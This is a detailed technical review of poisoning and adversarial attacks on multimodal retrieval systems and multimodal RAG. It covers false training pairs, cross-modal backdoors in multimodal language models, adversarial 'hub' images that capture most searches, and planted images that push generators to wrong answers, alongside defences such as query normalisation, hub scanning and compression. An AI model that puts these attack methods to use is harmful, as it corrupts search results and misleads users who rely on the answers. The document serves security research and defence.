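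The main Flickr-PASCAL run shows this kind of spread. With only the text encoder trained, 32 of the 125 sheep captions returned an aeroplane in first place, compared with 25 when only the image encoder was trained. But training the text encoder also left more captions with no aeroplane in the first five results (26 compared with 18) or the first 20 (five compared with two), and a few such captions were enough to pull down the average.

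The toy geometry suggests why changing the text encoder puts the target image first more often. When the sheep caption turns towards the aeroplane photograph, it also turns away from the sheep photograph, so the two photographs tie after 45 degrees. If only the aeroplane photograph turns, the sheep photograph still matches its caption perfectly, and a tie requires the full 90 degrees. If the caption and the aeroplane photograph turn equally, the photographs tie after 30 degrees each, or 60 in total.

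The pull may fade once training has reduced the angle between the caption and aeroplane embeddings by a certain amount, whichever encoder moved them. If so, training the text encoder alone should produce the most first places, followed by training both encoders and then the image encoder alone. The five-run averages follow this order, at 0.251, 0.208 and 0.130. The COCO run does too, but its scores represent only eight, three and two captions out of 250, so it adds little support. In the main Flickr-PASCAL run, training both encoders scored slightly higher than training the text encoder alone. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

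The long tail of failures could have a similar cause. When the image encoder changes, the aeroplane photographs move closer to sheep captions in general, which helps every sheep query. When only the text encoder changes, each caption must move separately, and one with unusual wording may overlap too little with the poisoned captions. Yang and colleagues also found that CLIP's text embeddings overlap more between classes than its image embeddings do, so genuine pairs about cows or dogs might counteract the poisoning for captions that mention those animals alongside sheep.

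Changing the text encoder works better for an attacker who wants to move one picture to the very top of the results, while changing the image encoder works slightly better for getting some unwanted picture onto most first pages. But an outsider who posts false pairs on the web can't choose which encoder the developer trains.

### Can altered images damage text search?

False pairs involve both media, so they can't show what happens when an attacker corrupts only one. Research on "unlearnable examples" comes closer. People add faint noise to their photographs before posting them, so that a model trained on them without permission learns little of use. In *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) applied two kinds of image noise to whole training sets and trained CLIP-style models from scratch. They also tested their own method, which adds noise to each image and a short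 text trigger to each caption.

The table gives the percentage of searches with a correct item in the first ten results. Lower numbers therefore mean more damage.

| Training data | Flickr30k, image to text | Flickr30k, text to image | COCO, image to text | COCO, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5 | 42.7 | 65.1 | 58.3 |
| Error-minimising image noise | 9.6 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial image noise | 36.7 | 35.6 | 63.8 | 57.1 |
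| Image noise and a three-word text trigger | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Error-minimising noise ruined search in both directions, although every caption stayed intact. The noise makes each image easy to match during training, so the loss falls quickly and $1-p_i$ in the derivation above shrinks before the encoders have learned much about the pictures' real content. The other kind of image noise did little harm, especially on COCO, so altering images ruins search only if the changes give training an easy shortcut.

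Damage from one side doesn't always affect both directions equally. On the much smaller Flickr8k dataset, the same error-minimising noise cut image-to-text scores by 39% but text-to-image scores by only 14%.

These results don't show how much the text encoder deteriorated. Every search uses both encoders, so a damaged image encoder would worsen retrieval in both directions even if the text encoder were perfect. The study has no test with altered text and clean images, so it can't show which encoder is hit harder. Comparing image noise alone with image noise plus a text trigger shows only what the trigger adds.

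Theory suggests that errors on one side can change what both encoders learn. Cai and colleagues model pairs whose images are accurate but whose captions leave out some attributes and get others wrong. In their example, the caption for an image of a large black cat calls the cat red and doesn't mention its size. Under their assumptions, the best-trained encoders keep only the attributes that the captions report reliably. The image encoder drops colour and size, even though both are visible in the images, because keeping them wouldn't help align the images with captions that don't reliably include them.

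This result fits widespread, random errors better than a targeted attack. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect training on a simplified loss, and errors that can change an attribute to any other value. An attacker who always pairs sheep with aeroplanes makes the same error every time, so the model can learn the false link instead of forgetting what sheep look like. The proof also applies no matter how rare the errors are, whereas real models tolerate some mistakes.

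### Backdoors that cross between media

The backdoors in *Under the Skin* crossed from text to images. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, attacked models that answer questions about images, sound and text. In these models, a small network called a connector translates the encoders' output into a form the language model can use. The researchers left the encoders and the language model unchanged and poisoned the connector, using 50 versions of a single sample from one medium along with 450 clean samples.

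The poisoned samples define a small region of the shared space that produces a fixed reply. To trigger this reply, the attacker alters another input until its embedding falls inside the region. The table shows how often PandaGPT, one of the models tested, gave the exact reply.

| Backdoor planted through | Activated by image | Activated by sound | Activated by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
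| Sound | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |

The modality gap hinders this attack because the attacker has to bring an embedding from one medium close to a particular point set by another, whereas a search compares images only with other images. Images had the lowest starting similarity to the region planted through sound, at 0.19, and this combination also had the lowest success rate. Even so, the attacker's adjustments raised the average similarity to 0.98.

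Crossing from one modality to the other takes deliberate work. Ordinary inputs never triggered the reply, so normal use would not set it off. The "text" attack changed numbers in the text embedding rather than the words themselves, so it doesn't show that someone could type a query that works. These models also generate answers rather than ranking a gallery, as retrieval models do.

### Which encoder moves further?

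To see which encoder changed more, Yang and colleagues embedded the same test captions and photographs with a clean model and a poisoned one. They then measured the cosine distance between each item's two embeddings, which would be zero if poisoning had no effect.

In the main text, image embeddings moved further than text embeddings on both Flickr-PASCAL and COCO, and the researchers suggest that the image encoder may be more affected. The differences were small, so they repeated the Flickr-PASCAL test five times for the appendix. The average distance in those runs was 0.103 for text and 0.094 for images. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.0071, and they concluded that text changes more. The paper doesn't reconcile this with the main text.

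A third comparison again suggests that the image side is hit harder. The original datasets give each photograph several captions, so training uses each photograph more often than each caption. To remove this imbalance, the researchers kept one caption per photograph.

| Data | Text distance | Image distance | Moved further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL, average of five runs | 0.103 | 0.094 | Text |
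| Flickr-PASCAL, one caption per photo | 0.044 | 0.047 | Image |
| COCO, one caption per photo | 0.047 | 0.064 | Image |

The difference in the balanced Flickr-PASCAL result is too small to show which encoder is hit harder. At 0.003, it is about as large as the standard deviation between the five repeated runs, and the paper reports only one balanced result. The COCO difference is larger, but it has no repeats either. Both distances on Flickr-PASCAL fell by about half when the researchers removed the extra captions. Ten epochs on the smaller dataset take only about a fifth as many training steps, which probably explains much of the drop.

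Even the statistically clear difference is tiny. Cosine distances of 0.103 and 0.094 correspond to rotations of about 26 and 25 degrees. Both are far larger than the few degrees that could make a false pair look genuine, which suggests that most of the movement has little to do with the attack.

Some of the change in the embeddings is probably ordinary variation. Two clean training runs can produce different embeddings if the data is in a different order, and the paper gives no distance between two clean models for comparison. The averages also cover the whole test set, so a large shift in the sheep captions and aeroplane photographs might barely change them.

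Moving embeddings can change a ranking only if images move relative to texts, or some items move relative to others. If training turned every image and text embedding by 25 degrees in the same way, the angles between them would stay the same, and so would the search results. Even if image and text embeddings move equally far, the damage may differ, because the text classes overlap more to begin with and a small turn could carry a caption further into another class.

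In the freezing experiment, which measures the effect on searches more directly, the image encoder has more influence on the average rank and the text encoder has more influence on which result ranks first. A better test of movement would follow the sheep captions and aeroplane photographs separately, compare their shifts with those between two clean models, and repeat the runs on several datasets. Until someone does that, there is no good reason to monitor only one encoder.

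## Can one planted image capture searches without any retraining?

One planted image can capture most searches of a gallery without any change to the encoders. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, one slightly altered image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 COCO captions. The captions describe 5,000 different photographs, so the image was irrelevant to nearly all of them.

In *Towards Making a Trojan-horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval*, Hu, Chen and Li (2022) report what they call the first study of this threat. They put a QR code on advertisements and hid a pattern in it that made the advertisements appear in searches containing a chosen word. Newer attacks spread fainter changes over the whole picture and need no visible code.

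### Moving a picture towards a set of queries

The attacker starts with a picture $x$ to promote and a set $S$ of queries that should return it. The attack then looks for the small change $\delta$ to the pixels that brings the picture closest to those queries:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{q\in S}\cos\big(f_T(q),\,f_I(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $f_T$ is the text encoder, $f_I$ is the image encoder, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any colour value in the picture may change. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets each one change by at most four steps, which a viewer is unlikely to notice. The calculation resembles training, except that the encoders' weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

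Adding queries to $S$ doesn't give the picture several places to be at once. If $g$ is the picture's embedding and every embedding has length 1, the sum simplifies to

$$\sum_{q\in S} q\cdot g=|S|\;c\cdot g,\qquad c=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q\in S}q$$

The image's embedding therefore moves towards the average $c$ of the query embeddings. The image captures one request if $S$ holds different wordings of that request, and becomes a hub if $S$ holds random queries.

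### When the attacker doesn't know the user's wording

Lazzaro and colleagues designed an attack called Collisio for attackers who know what users will look for but not how they will phrase it. They tested it on photographs that different people had captioned, using one caption as the query the attacker knew and the others as the queries that users typed. For each of 500 photographs, they picked an unrelated image at random and altered it to match the known caption. The gallery held 1,000 pictures for Flickr30k and 5,000 for COCO.

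The table gives the results at the smaller pixel limit, 4/255, before the attacker adds any paraphrases. BLIP-2 is a newer and more accurate model than CLIP.

| Model | Gallery | Known wording, Hit@1 | Unseen wording, Hit@1 | Unseen wording, Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT | Flickr30k | 100.0% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| CLIP ViT | COCO | 100.0% | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| BLIP-2 | Flickr30k | 85.2% | 31.0% | 80.7% |
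| BLIP-2 | COCO | 67.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |

Against CLIP, an image built for one caption works for most of the others. BLIP-2 is harder to attack because it matches pictures and captions more closely. On Flickr30k, it ranks the correct picture first for 85.1% of ordinary queries, compared with 61.2% for CLIP, so the planted image must outrank a stronger match. Doubling the pixel limit raised Hit@1 from 31.0% to 49.0% against BLIP-2. The gain was much smaller against CLIP, where Hit@1 rose to 92.6%.

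The attack also takes little compute. Altering one image took about 2.4 seconds for CLIP and 34 seconds for BLIP-2 on a workstation with two large GPUs, not counting the time to produce paraphrases.

### What paraphrases add

Lazzaro and colleagues generated extra wordings of the known query by replacing words with synonyms, asking a language model to rephrase it, or running it on the target search engine and having another model describe the pictures returned. The last method requires access to the search engine, but it can reveal details of the genuine picture that other users are likely to mention.

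The table shows Hit@1 on Flickr30k at the smaller pixel limit. In each case, the attacker keeps the extra wordings closest to the known query.

| Source of extra wordings | CLIP ViT, 1 added | CLIP ViT, 15 added | BLIP-2, 1 added | BLIP-2, 15 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 89.2% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Synonyms | 88.9% | 89.1% | 31.7% | 31.8% |
| Language model | 89.9% | 91.0% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
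| Descriptions of the top result | 91.1% | 88.8% | 38.6% | 24.3% |
| Descriptions of the top five results | 90.9% | 94.0% | 37.0% | 29.1% |

The extra wordings did not always help in the paper's own results, although it describes them as "always beneficial". Synonyms had almost no effect. A single description of the top result raised BLIP-2's Hit@1 from 31.0% to 38.6%, but using fifteen lowered it to 24.3%.

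A likely reason is that many descriptions pull the average away from the attacker's original query. The image then comes fairly close to more wordings but beats the genuine picture less often. The rise in Hit@5 from 80.7% to 83.0%, in the same test that lowered Hit@1, fits this explanation. Poorly chosen wordings do more harm. When the researchers picked 15 descriptions of the top five results at random, without checking how close they were to the query, BLIP-2's Hit@1 fell to 8.1%.

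The ranking method matters more than the paraphrases do. BLIP-2 can also rank pictures by an image-text matching score instead of cosine similarity. Lazzaro and colleagues tested this with an image still optimised for cosine similarity, as an attacker who didn't know the ranking method might do. On Flickr30k, the share of unseen wordings for which the image ranked first (Hit@1) fell to 4.7%, but the image was still in the top five for 71.8% (Hit@5). The matching score also improved ordinary search, putting the correct picture first for 90.0% of queries, so a stronger ranking method may be a useful defence against an attacker who hasn't prepared for it.

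Collisio should not affect unrelated searches, and it mostly doesn't. With the larger pixel limit, the planted image lowered the share of other Flickr30k queries that returned the correct picture first from 61.1% to 58.3% on CLIP, and from 85.1% to 85.0% on BLIP-2. On CLIP, an image built for one request therefore also ranked first in nearly 3% of searches for something else.

### One image for almost every query

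Zhang and colleagues tried to make that side effect as large as possible in their study of adversarial hubs, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026. To make a universal hub, they altered a random picture so that it lay close to the average of 100 randomly chosen COCO captions. They then searched a gallery of 5,000 pictures with all 25,000 captions, and repeated the experiment with 100 different hubs.

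| Encoder | Hub ranked first | Hub in first ten | Correct picture first, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% | 48.4% → 10.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 84.4% | 98.9% | 48.5% → 11.3% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 28.3% → 1.4% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% | 18.8% → 8.8% |

OpenCLIP is an open implementation of CLIP, and the other two models also embed sound. The strongest natural hub in the ImageBind gallery, an unaltered picture, ranked first for only 102 captions.

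These hubs used a pixel limit of 16/255, four times the smaller limit in the Collisio tests. At 8/255, the ImageBind hub ranked first for 62.8% of captions. Building it from more than 100 captions brought little gain.

An operator who checks only whether the correct picture is in the first ten results could easily miss the attack, because the damage was almost entirely to the top result. The hub takes only one place in each list, so the share of ImageBind searches with the correct picture in the first ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

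### Why the centre beats the right answer

One hub image can outrank thousands of correct ones because images and their captions are only loosely aligned in the shared embedding space. In ImageBind, an image's similarity to its own caption averages only 0.311, while the hub's similarity to all the text queries averaged 0.392. The hub only has to match a caption better than the correct image does, even if neither match is close.

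Captions lie closer to their common centre than to each other. For $N$ caption embeddings $q_i$ of length 1, with average $c$, the mean similarity to the centre is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(c,q_i)=\|c\|=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}q_i\cdot q_j}$$

The expression under the root is the average similarity between two captions. Zhang and colleagues report 0.219 for this, and its square root, 0.47, is close to the 0.454 they measured between the captions and their centre. An image exactly at the centre would have a much higher average similarity to the captions than genuine matches do, and the hub reached most of that similarity.

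The modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings, keeps ordinary images out of this position. A random image has an average similarity of 0.014 to all the texts. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) had already presented single images that scored highly for many different prompts, and it gave the same explanation. Genuine pairs score low, so an artificial image can score higher than any of them.

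An attacker can also exploit the centre in the other direction, by planting a text that captures image queries. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* averages the embeddings of many images, then searches for a string of words whose embedding is close to that average. With OpenAI's CLIP, adding one such text to the COCO captions reduced the share of images with a correct caption in first place from 50.5% to 44.2%. The share fell further with DFN5B-CLIP, a much more accurate model, from 70.4% to 41.1%, so a model that is better at ordinary search isn't necessarily more resistant to this attack.

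The hub texts are nonsense, so a person reading the gallery would notice one immediately, but an altered image can still look like a normal advertisement.

### Image-to-image search resists better

A similarity of 0.39 to a text query is enough to outrank a genuine match that scores 0.31. The same score is much less competitive when the query is an image, because images lie closer to each other than to texts. In ImageBind, two random images have an average similarity of 0.292, and two pictures of the same thing usually score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why image-to-image search is harder to capture.

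They tested the hub on photographs of 200 bird species, with one gallery picture of each. It ranked first for 5.5% of queries with ImageBind and 4.1% with OpenCLIP's ViT. It reached the top ten for 87.7% and 90.7%, although ten results cover only 5% of this gallery. The hub was therefore close to most queries, but usually not as close as the best genuine match. The bird gallery is smaller and more uniform than COCO, so some of the difference between the two kinds of search may come from the data.

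Text-only databases have a similar limit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found that the area around the centre of a collection is nearly empty, so an embedding placed there has few competitors nearby. But malicious embeddings placed at the overall centre, making up 1% of the database, filled only about 30% of the top ten results. Dividing the collection into clusters and placing embeddings at the centre of each raised the figure to about 80%. The attack was weaker for queries with close genuine neighbours, which image queries usually have in an image gallery.

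### Hubs for one topic

A universal hub is conspicuous because it turns up everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also built hubs that each targeted a single concept, defined by either a word or a cluster of captions with related meanings. They used 100 words for visible things and divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters.

A word hub ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing its word and in the top ten for 61.7%. A cluster hub ranked first for 100% of the captions in its cluster. Captions in a cluster are already close together, but captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their average matches many of them poorly.

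The researchers seem to have built each concept hub from the same captions they used to test it, so the 100% figure doesn't show that the hub works on new wordings. In a more informative experiment, they built hubs from the captions of other datasets and tested them on COCO captions about the same topics. Cluster hubs ranked first for 96.7% of queries when the captions came from a sound dataset, 91.1% with a video dataset and 71.6% with a bird dataset. Word hubs ranked first for 18.2% to 67.1% of queries, though these tests used a different set of words. An attacker evidently doesn't need a sample of the real queries to capture searches on a topic.

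Universal hubs were more sensitive to the choice of captions. With captions from the same three datasets, the hubs ranked first for 10.6%, 35.8% and 4.8% of COCO queries.

Cluster hubs are easier to detect than their narrow targets suggest. An average cluster contains only 25 captions, but these hubs ranked first for 8.6% of COCO captions overall, or about 2,150. That is about 20 times as many as the strongest natural hub. Word hubs ranked first for only 0.2% of captions overall and would be much harder to spot by counting first-place rankings.

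### Query normalisation

*Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) offers a defence that researchers developed against natural hubs. The operator keeps a bank of typical queries and measures how similar each gallery item is to them. If the top result for a new query is an item that also came first for a query in the bank, the system recalculates the scores as

$$\text{score}=\frac{e^{\beta s}}{\sum_{b\in B}e^{\beta s_b}}$$

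Here $s$ is an item's similarity to the user's query, $s_b$ is its similarity to query $b$, and $B$ contains the queries in the bank most similar to that item. The positive number $\beta$ controls the strength of the correction. An item that is similar to everything gets a large denominator, which lowers its score.

For example, let $\beta$ be 20 and $B$ hold ten queries. A universal hub with a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query and to all ten bank queries scores 0.1. A genuine picture with a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query and 0.01 to each bank query scores about 40, so it outranks the hub. But if the bank has no queries about a concept hub's topic, that hub could have a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query and 0.01 to each bank query. It would then score about 200 and rank above the genuine picture.

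The measurements show the same pattern.

| Hub | Queries tested | Hit@1 without the defence | Hit@1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Word | Containing the word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Cluster | In the cluster | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Cluster | All | 8.6% | 0.1% |

Against universal hubs, the defence restored ordinary search almost completely, with the correct picture ranked first for 49.7% of queries. Against cluster hubs, it left nearly all of the hub's first-place rankings for the queries the attacker had targeted and removed those for other queries, which made the hub harder to notice.

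Normalisation also needs regular updates, because a newly planted hub can escape correction until the operator next recalculates the items' similarities. With a faster version of the defence, the universal hub still appeared in the first ten results for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% for the full version. The bank must also resemble real queries. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) found that ordinary search got significantly worse when the bank came from a different dataset.

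### Scanning the gallery for hubs

An operator can also search for hubs and delete them instead of correcting scores. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* that runs thousands of sample queries and flags items that appear in results unusually often or for unusually varied topics. They planted ten universal hubs in a COCO gallery of about 5,000 pictures. The scanner ranked nine of them in its top ten and all ten in its top 20.

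Concept hubs were harder to find. In a test with ten concept hubs and 15 harmless universal hubs, the universal hubs filled all ten places on the review list. The scanner did score concept hubs above other items in 99.5% of comparisons. At that rate, about 25 other items in a gallery of 5,000 would score above a typical concept hub, so a somewhat longer list would probably have included many of the concept hubs. The researchers found all ten when they scanned using only queries on the target topic, but an operator would have to know which topics to check.

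Whether a scan works can depend on the choice of sample queries. Li and colleagues tested a similar scan that used items from the database itself as queries. On one dataset, it reduced the share of malicious results in the first ten from 77% to 7% when the attacker had worked from the stored embeddings, but only from 93% to 92% when the attacker had worked from likely user queries. Attackers who build adversarial hubs for image search also start from likely queries, so an operator should scan with realistic text searches as well as gallery images. Habler and colleagues have not yet tested their scanner against attackers who design hubs to avoid it.

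### Attackers who can't see the encoder

In the results so far, the attacker has a copy of the encoders. Zhang and colleagues also built universal hubs on three of their four models and tested the hubs on the fourth.

| Target | Hit@1 with a hub built on the other models | Hit@1 after 100,000 requests to the target |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 4.6% |
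| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The two successes are less surprising given that ImageBind uses OpenCLIP's ViT as its core image encoder, so the attacker's models included one closely related to each target. Without a closely related model, the hub ranked first for at most 0.2% of captions, compared with the 0.02% expected for a random picture.

The attack in the last column uses no similar model and instead adjusts the image through repeated requests to the target's encoder. It worked to some extent on every model, with Hit@10 between 15% and 23%. However, it used 100,000 requests for one image, which a provider should easily notice.

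Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image-to-image search application from Pinecone, which sells embedding databases. They knew only that the application used some version of CLIP. Their hub ranked first for 7.5% of bird queries and in the top five for 31.7%. A private encoder therefore offers real protection only if it isn't closely related to a public one.

### Does compression help?

Compressing every picture before embedding it can erase some of the attacker's faint changes. Lazzaro and colleagues conclude that this works well, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that it fails, but their tests were very different.

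| | Lazzaro and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Mild JPEG compression alone | JPEG, blur, colour changes, flips and two geometric distortions |
| Attack | An image for one request | A universal hub |
| Attacker prepared for the defence | No | Yes |
| Cost to ordinary search | Up to 3.2 points of top-1 accuracy on Flickr30k | Top-1 accuracy down by 14.1% on average |
| Result | Large drop in attack success | Hub still first for 24.6% of queries |

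The 14.1% is a poor guide to JPEG because it averages over harsher changes, such as blurring and distorting the picture. In the tests by Lazzaro and colleagues, JPEG at a quality setting of 94 out of 100 did not clearly affect CLIP's ordinary accuracy, and it still worked when the attacker changed the pixels more strongly. A setting of 99 was too gentle to stop these stronger changes, while a setting of 89 was the most effective but caused the 3.2-point loss.

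The hub that the attacker built to survive the transformations still ranked first for 24.6% of captions, or about 6,000, far more than any natural hub. Without the transformations, the same kind of hub ranked first for 85.1%. The transformations therefore made the attack much weaker, but not weak enough for them to be a reliable defense.

Mild JPEG compression is easy to apply and hinders attackers who haven't prepared for it. Lazzaro and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has prepared might get around it, and neither study tested mild compression alone against such an attacker.

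### Encoders trained to resist small changes

An operator can also replace the image encoder with one trained to resist small pixel changes. Lazzaro and colleagues tested FARE2 and FARE4, two versions of CLIP that had been fine-tuned on deliberately altered images. FARE4, which was trained on stronger changes, resisted the attack better. It kept Collisio's Hit@1 below 20% even at a pixel limit of 16/255, but at that limit the planted image still reached the top five for more than 40% of Flickr30k queries.

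It is hard to measure from these results how much FARE's resistance reduces accuracy in ordinary searches. FARE2 ranked the correct picture first for 67.5% of Flickr30k queries and FARE4 for 62.4%, both slightly better than the standard CLIP model in the study. But the FARE models use a larger image encoder, and the researchers didn't test an ordinary CLIP model of the same size. The gap between FARE2 and FARE4 suggests that extra resistance lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. BLIP-2, with no special training, reached 85.1%.

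Zhang and colleagues doubt that this kind of training can work for retrieval at scale. They argue that researchers have mostly shown it on small, simple image collections, and that an encoder must stay sensitive to small differences to tell similar pictures apart. The FARE results partly address these doubts, since they come from a large model and realistic photographs. But they cover only images built for one request, and a universal hub may need a different test because it has to beat many weak matches rather than one strong one. Changing the encoder also means embedding the whole gallery again, which takes a lot of computation for a site with millions of pictures.

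## What happens when a model answers from the poisoned results?

A single planted picture can change a model's answer, but the attack can still fail after the picture is retrieved. In one experiment, a planted image reached the top three results for every question but spoiled fewer than a quarter of the answers that good evidence would have made correct.

Multimodal RAG puts a model between the search results and the user. Suppose a traveller photographs a building and asks when it was finished. A retriever, often a pair of encoders like CLIP's, ranks the records in a knowledge base, a gallery of images that usually have text attached. The system passes the top few records to a second model, the generator, which uses them to write an answer. Someone browsing image results can ignore an obviously wrong image, but the traveller normally sees only the answer and has to rely on the generator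 to filter out wrong records.

### Two conditions, one product

The retriever must return the planted item, and the item must then change the answer. The overall success rate is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{wrong answer}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured retrieval and answering separately. They added one edited image per question to a collection of 30,000 COCO photographs. Their strongest retriever ranked the edited image first for 84.05% of questions. When they gave the edited images directly to Claude Sonnet 4.6, it gave the attacker's chosen answer for 69.5% of questions. The product of these two rates is 58.4%, and the full system gave the attacker's answer for 58.97% of questions. With a CLIP retriever, the retrieval rate was 66.75%, the product was 46.4%, and the full system gave the attacker's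 answer for 46.35% of questions.

The 69.5% covers all the edited images, including those the retriever missed, so the match could have been less close. The close match suggests that easily retrieved images are about as persuasive as the others.

The opening example comes from *FAIRP*, which planted irrelevant pictures in a system that passes three records to the generator. With a SigLIP retriever that compared only images, at least one planted picture reached the top three for every question, whether the attacker planted one or three. But the attack's success rate rose from 22.8% with one picture to 95.2% with three. With only one planted picture, the generator still receives two genuine records and can often answer from those.

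### When the attacker also writes the caption

An attacker who controls both the picture and its text can use the picture to make the record rank high and the text to supply the wrong answer. In the mismatched version, the picture shows what the user asked about, and may even be a copy of the user's own photograph, while the text describes something else. This record ranks well, but anyone who compares the two can notice the conflict. In the matching version, the attacker starts with the false text and finds or generates a picture that fits it. The record looks consistent, but its picture may need small pixel changes, like those used for planted gallery images, to rank high enough.

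These attacks need very few records. Five planted pairs in a knowledge base of 481,782 records have produced success rates of up to 98% on InfoSeek, a set of questions about photographs.

*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests a local attack and a global one. The local attack plants false information for one question, along with a generated picture. It succeeded up to 56% of the time for attackers with restricted access to the system, and it transferred to four retrievers without further adjustment. The global attack plants a single item meant to be retrieved for every question, without promoting a particular false answer. It reduced the generator's accuracy to 0%. Both results measure the final answers, so they combine the two conditions.

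### What changes when the system writes the caption

Many systems generate captions automatically when someone adds an image, so an attacker can't supply the text that carried the false claim in the earlier attacks. *FAIRP* adapted such attacks to a knowledge base that accepts only images and writes its own captions, and their average success rate was 2.3%.

The attacks failed in two ways. If the attacker copied the user's picture, the system retrieved it but gave it an accurate caption, so the generator received no false text from it. If the attacker had adjusted an unrelated picture to work together with a malicious text, replacing that text moved the combined embedding away from the query, and the record dropped out of the top three.

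A little arithmetic shows how much the caption matters to the ranking. Some retrievers add a record's image and text embeddings together with equal weight and compare the result with the query. If each embedding has length 1, the record's score is

$$\frac{s_I+s_T}{\sqrt{2+2c}}$$

where $s_I$ is the similarity between the query and the image, $s_T$ is the similarity between the query and the caption, and $c$ is the similarity between the image and its own caption. Suppose $c$ is 0.25 and the best genuine record scores 0.50. The planted record then needs $s_I+s_T$ to exceed 0.79. An attacker who can write a caption with a similarity of 0.50 to the query needs only 0.29 from the image. If the system writes an accurate caption about an unrelated scene, with a similarity of 0.10, the image has to reach 0.69.

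*FAIRP* adjusts the pixels until the image alone scores 0.3 higher than the best genuine record, to allow for the caption lowering the poisoned record's score.

### Putting the lie in the picture

Vis-Poison starts from a genuine picture that answers the question and edits the detail on which the answer depends. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, the attacker would change only the foot. The picture stays relevant, so the retriever still finds it. An automatic caption usually describes the whole bird without mentioning its toes, but the question later makes the generator focus on the altered foot.

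The attacker needs no access to the retriever, the captioning model or the generator. Liang and colleagues tested systems that search by caption and systems that compare the question directly with the images. In the largest collections, which held 30,000 photographs, the retriever ranked the edited picture first for 57% to 88% of questions. Across six generators, the full system gave the attacker's chosen answer for 40% to 65% of questions.

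These rates cover only the questions for which the researchers' automatic process produced a usable picture in a single attempt, which were 4,416 of 6,046, or 73%. In the 59% case above, an attacker who tried each question once would therefore succeed on roughly 43% of all questions, though a real attacker could try again.

The generators followed some types of false detail more often than others. They followed colour changes 87% of the time and object replacements 83% of the time, but changes to the number of objects only 58% of the time and changes to the layout of a scene only 54%.

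Even on questions the generators had answered correctly without a picture, the edited picture led them to give the attacker's answer in 62.4% of cases. This may partly reflect how RAG is meant to work, since retrieved evidence is supposed to correct the model's memory. Across the whole test set, genuine pictures raised the generators' average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%. A generator that relied less on pictures would resist more of the false ones, but it would probably lose some of this accuracy gain.

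### Crowding out the evidence

In *FAIRP*, by contrast, the attacker alters the pixels of pictures unrelated to the question until they rank above the useful records, without trying to choose the wrong answer. The generator then receives accurate captions of irrelevant scenes and lacks the evidence it needs.

The main experiment used the full InfoSeek knowledge base, 1,000 questions, and three planted pictures for each question. When retrieval gave images and text equal weight, the attack's average success rate across three retrievers and four generators was 77.6%. This rate is based only on questions that the generator answered wrongly without retrieval and correctly with clean retrieval. In one of the strongest results, the attack succeeded on 236 of 252 such questions, which is 93.7% of the eligible questions and 23.6% of all 1,000.

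Clean retrieval raised overall accuracy from 17.4% to 30.4% on average, and the attack brought it back down to 17.2%, about the same as with no knowledge base. For some of the questions it got wrong, the system only said it didn't know, which is less harmful than a confident falsehood. In the paper's example, it correctly names a grape species before the attack and answers "Unknown" afterwards.

Both papers also have results for one planted image and a generator that receives only the first result, so these make the fairest comparison.

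| | Vis-Poison | FAIRP |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | 30,000 photographs from COCO or Flickr30k | 481,782 InfoSeek records |
| Attacker's access | None | The retriever's image encoder and the captioning model |
| Retrievers | Caption search, CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding | UniIR, SigLIP and CLIP |
| Planted image ranked first | 57% to 88% | 72% to 98% |
| Answer-level success | 40% to 65% | 42% to 98% |
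| What counts as success | The attacker's chosen answer | Any wrong answer to a question that retrieval had fixed |

FAIRP's answer-level success varies widely, mostly because of the retrievers. With UniIR, the planted image ranked first for 98.1% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 98.0% of eligible questions when a fixed rule checked the answers. With SigLIP, the figures were 71.9% and 48.3%. Questions were eligible if clean retrieval had found good evidence for them, so the planted image may have had stronger competitors there than in the average search.

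### When the retriever combines image and text scores

Giving the text more weight can make image-only attacks much weaker. In a further test, *FAIRP* added the pictures it had built for InfoSeek, unchanged, to the knowledge base of another dataset, WebQA, and varied how much each record's image counted towards its score.

| Weight of the image | Retriever | Planted image in the first three | Answer-level success across four generators |
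|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | UniIR | 93.7% | 50% to 61% |
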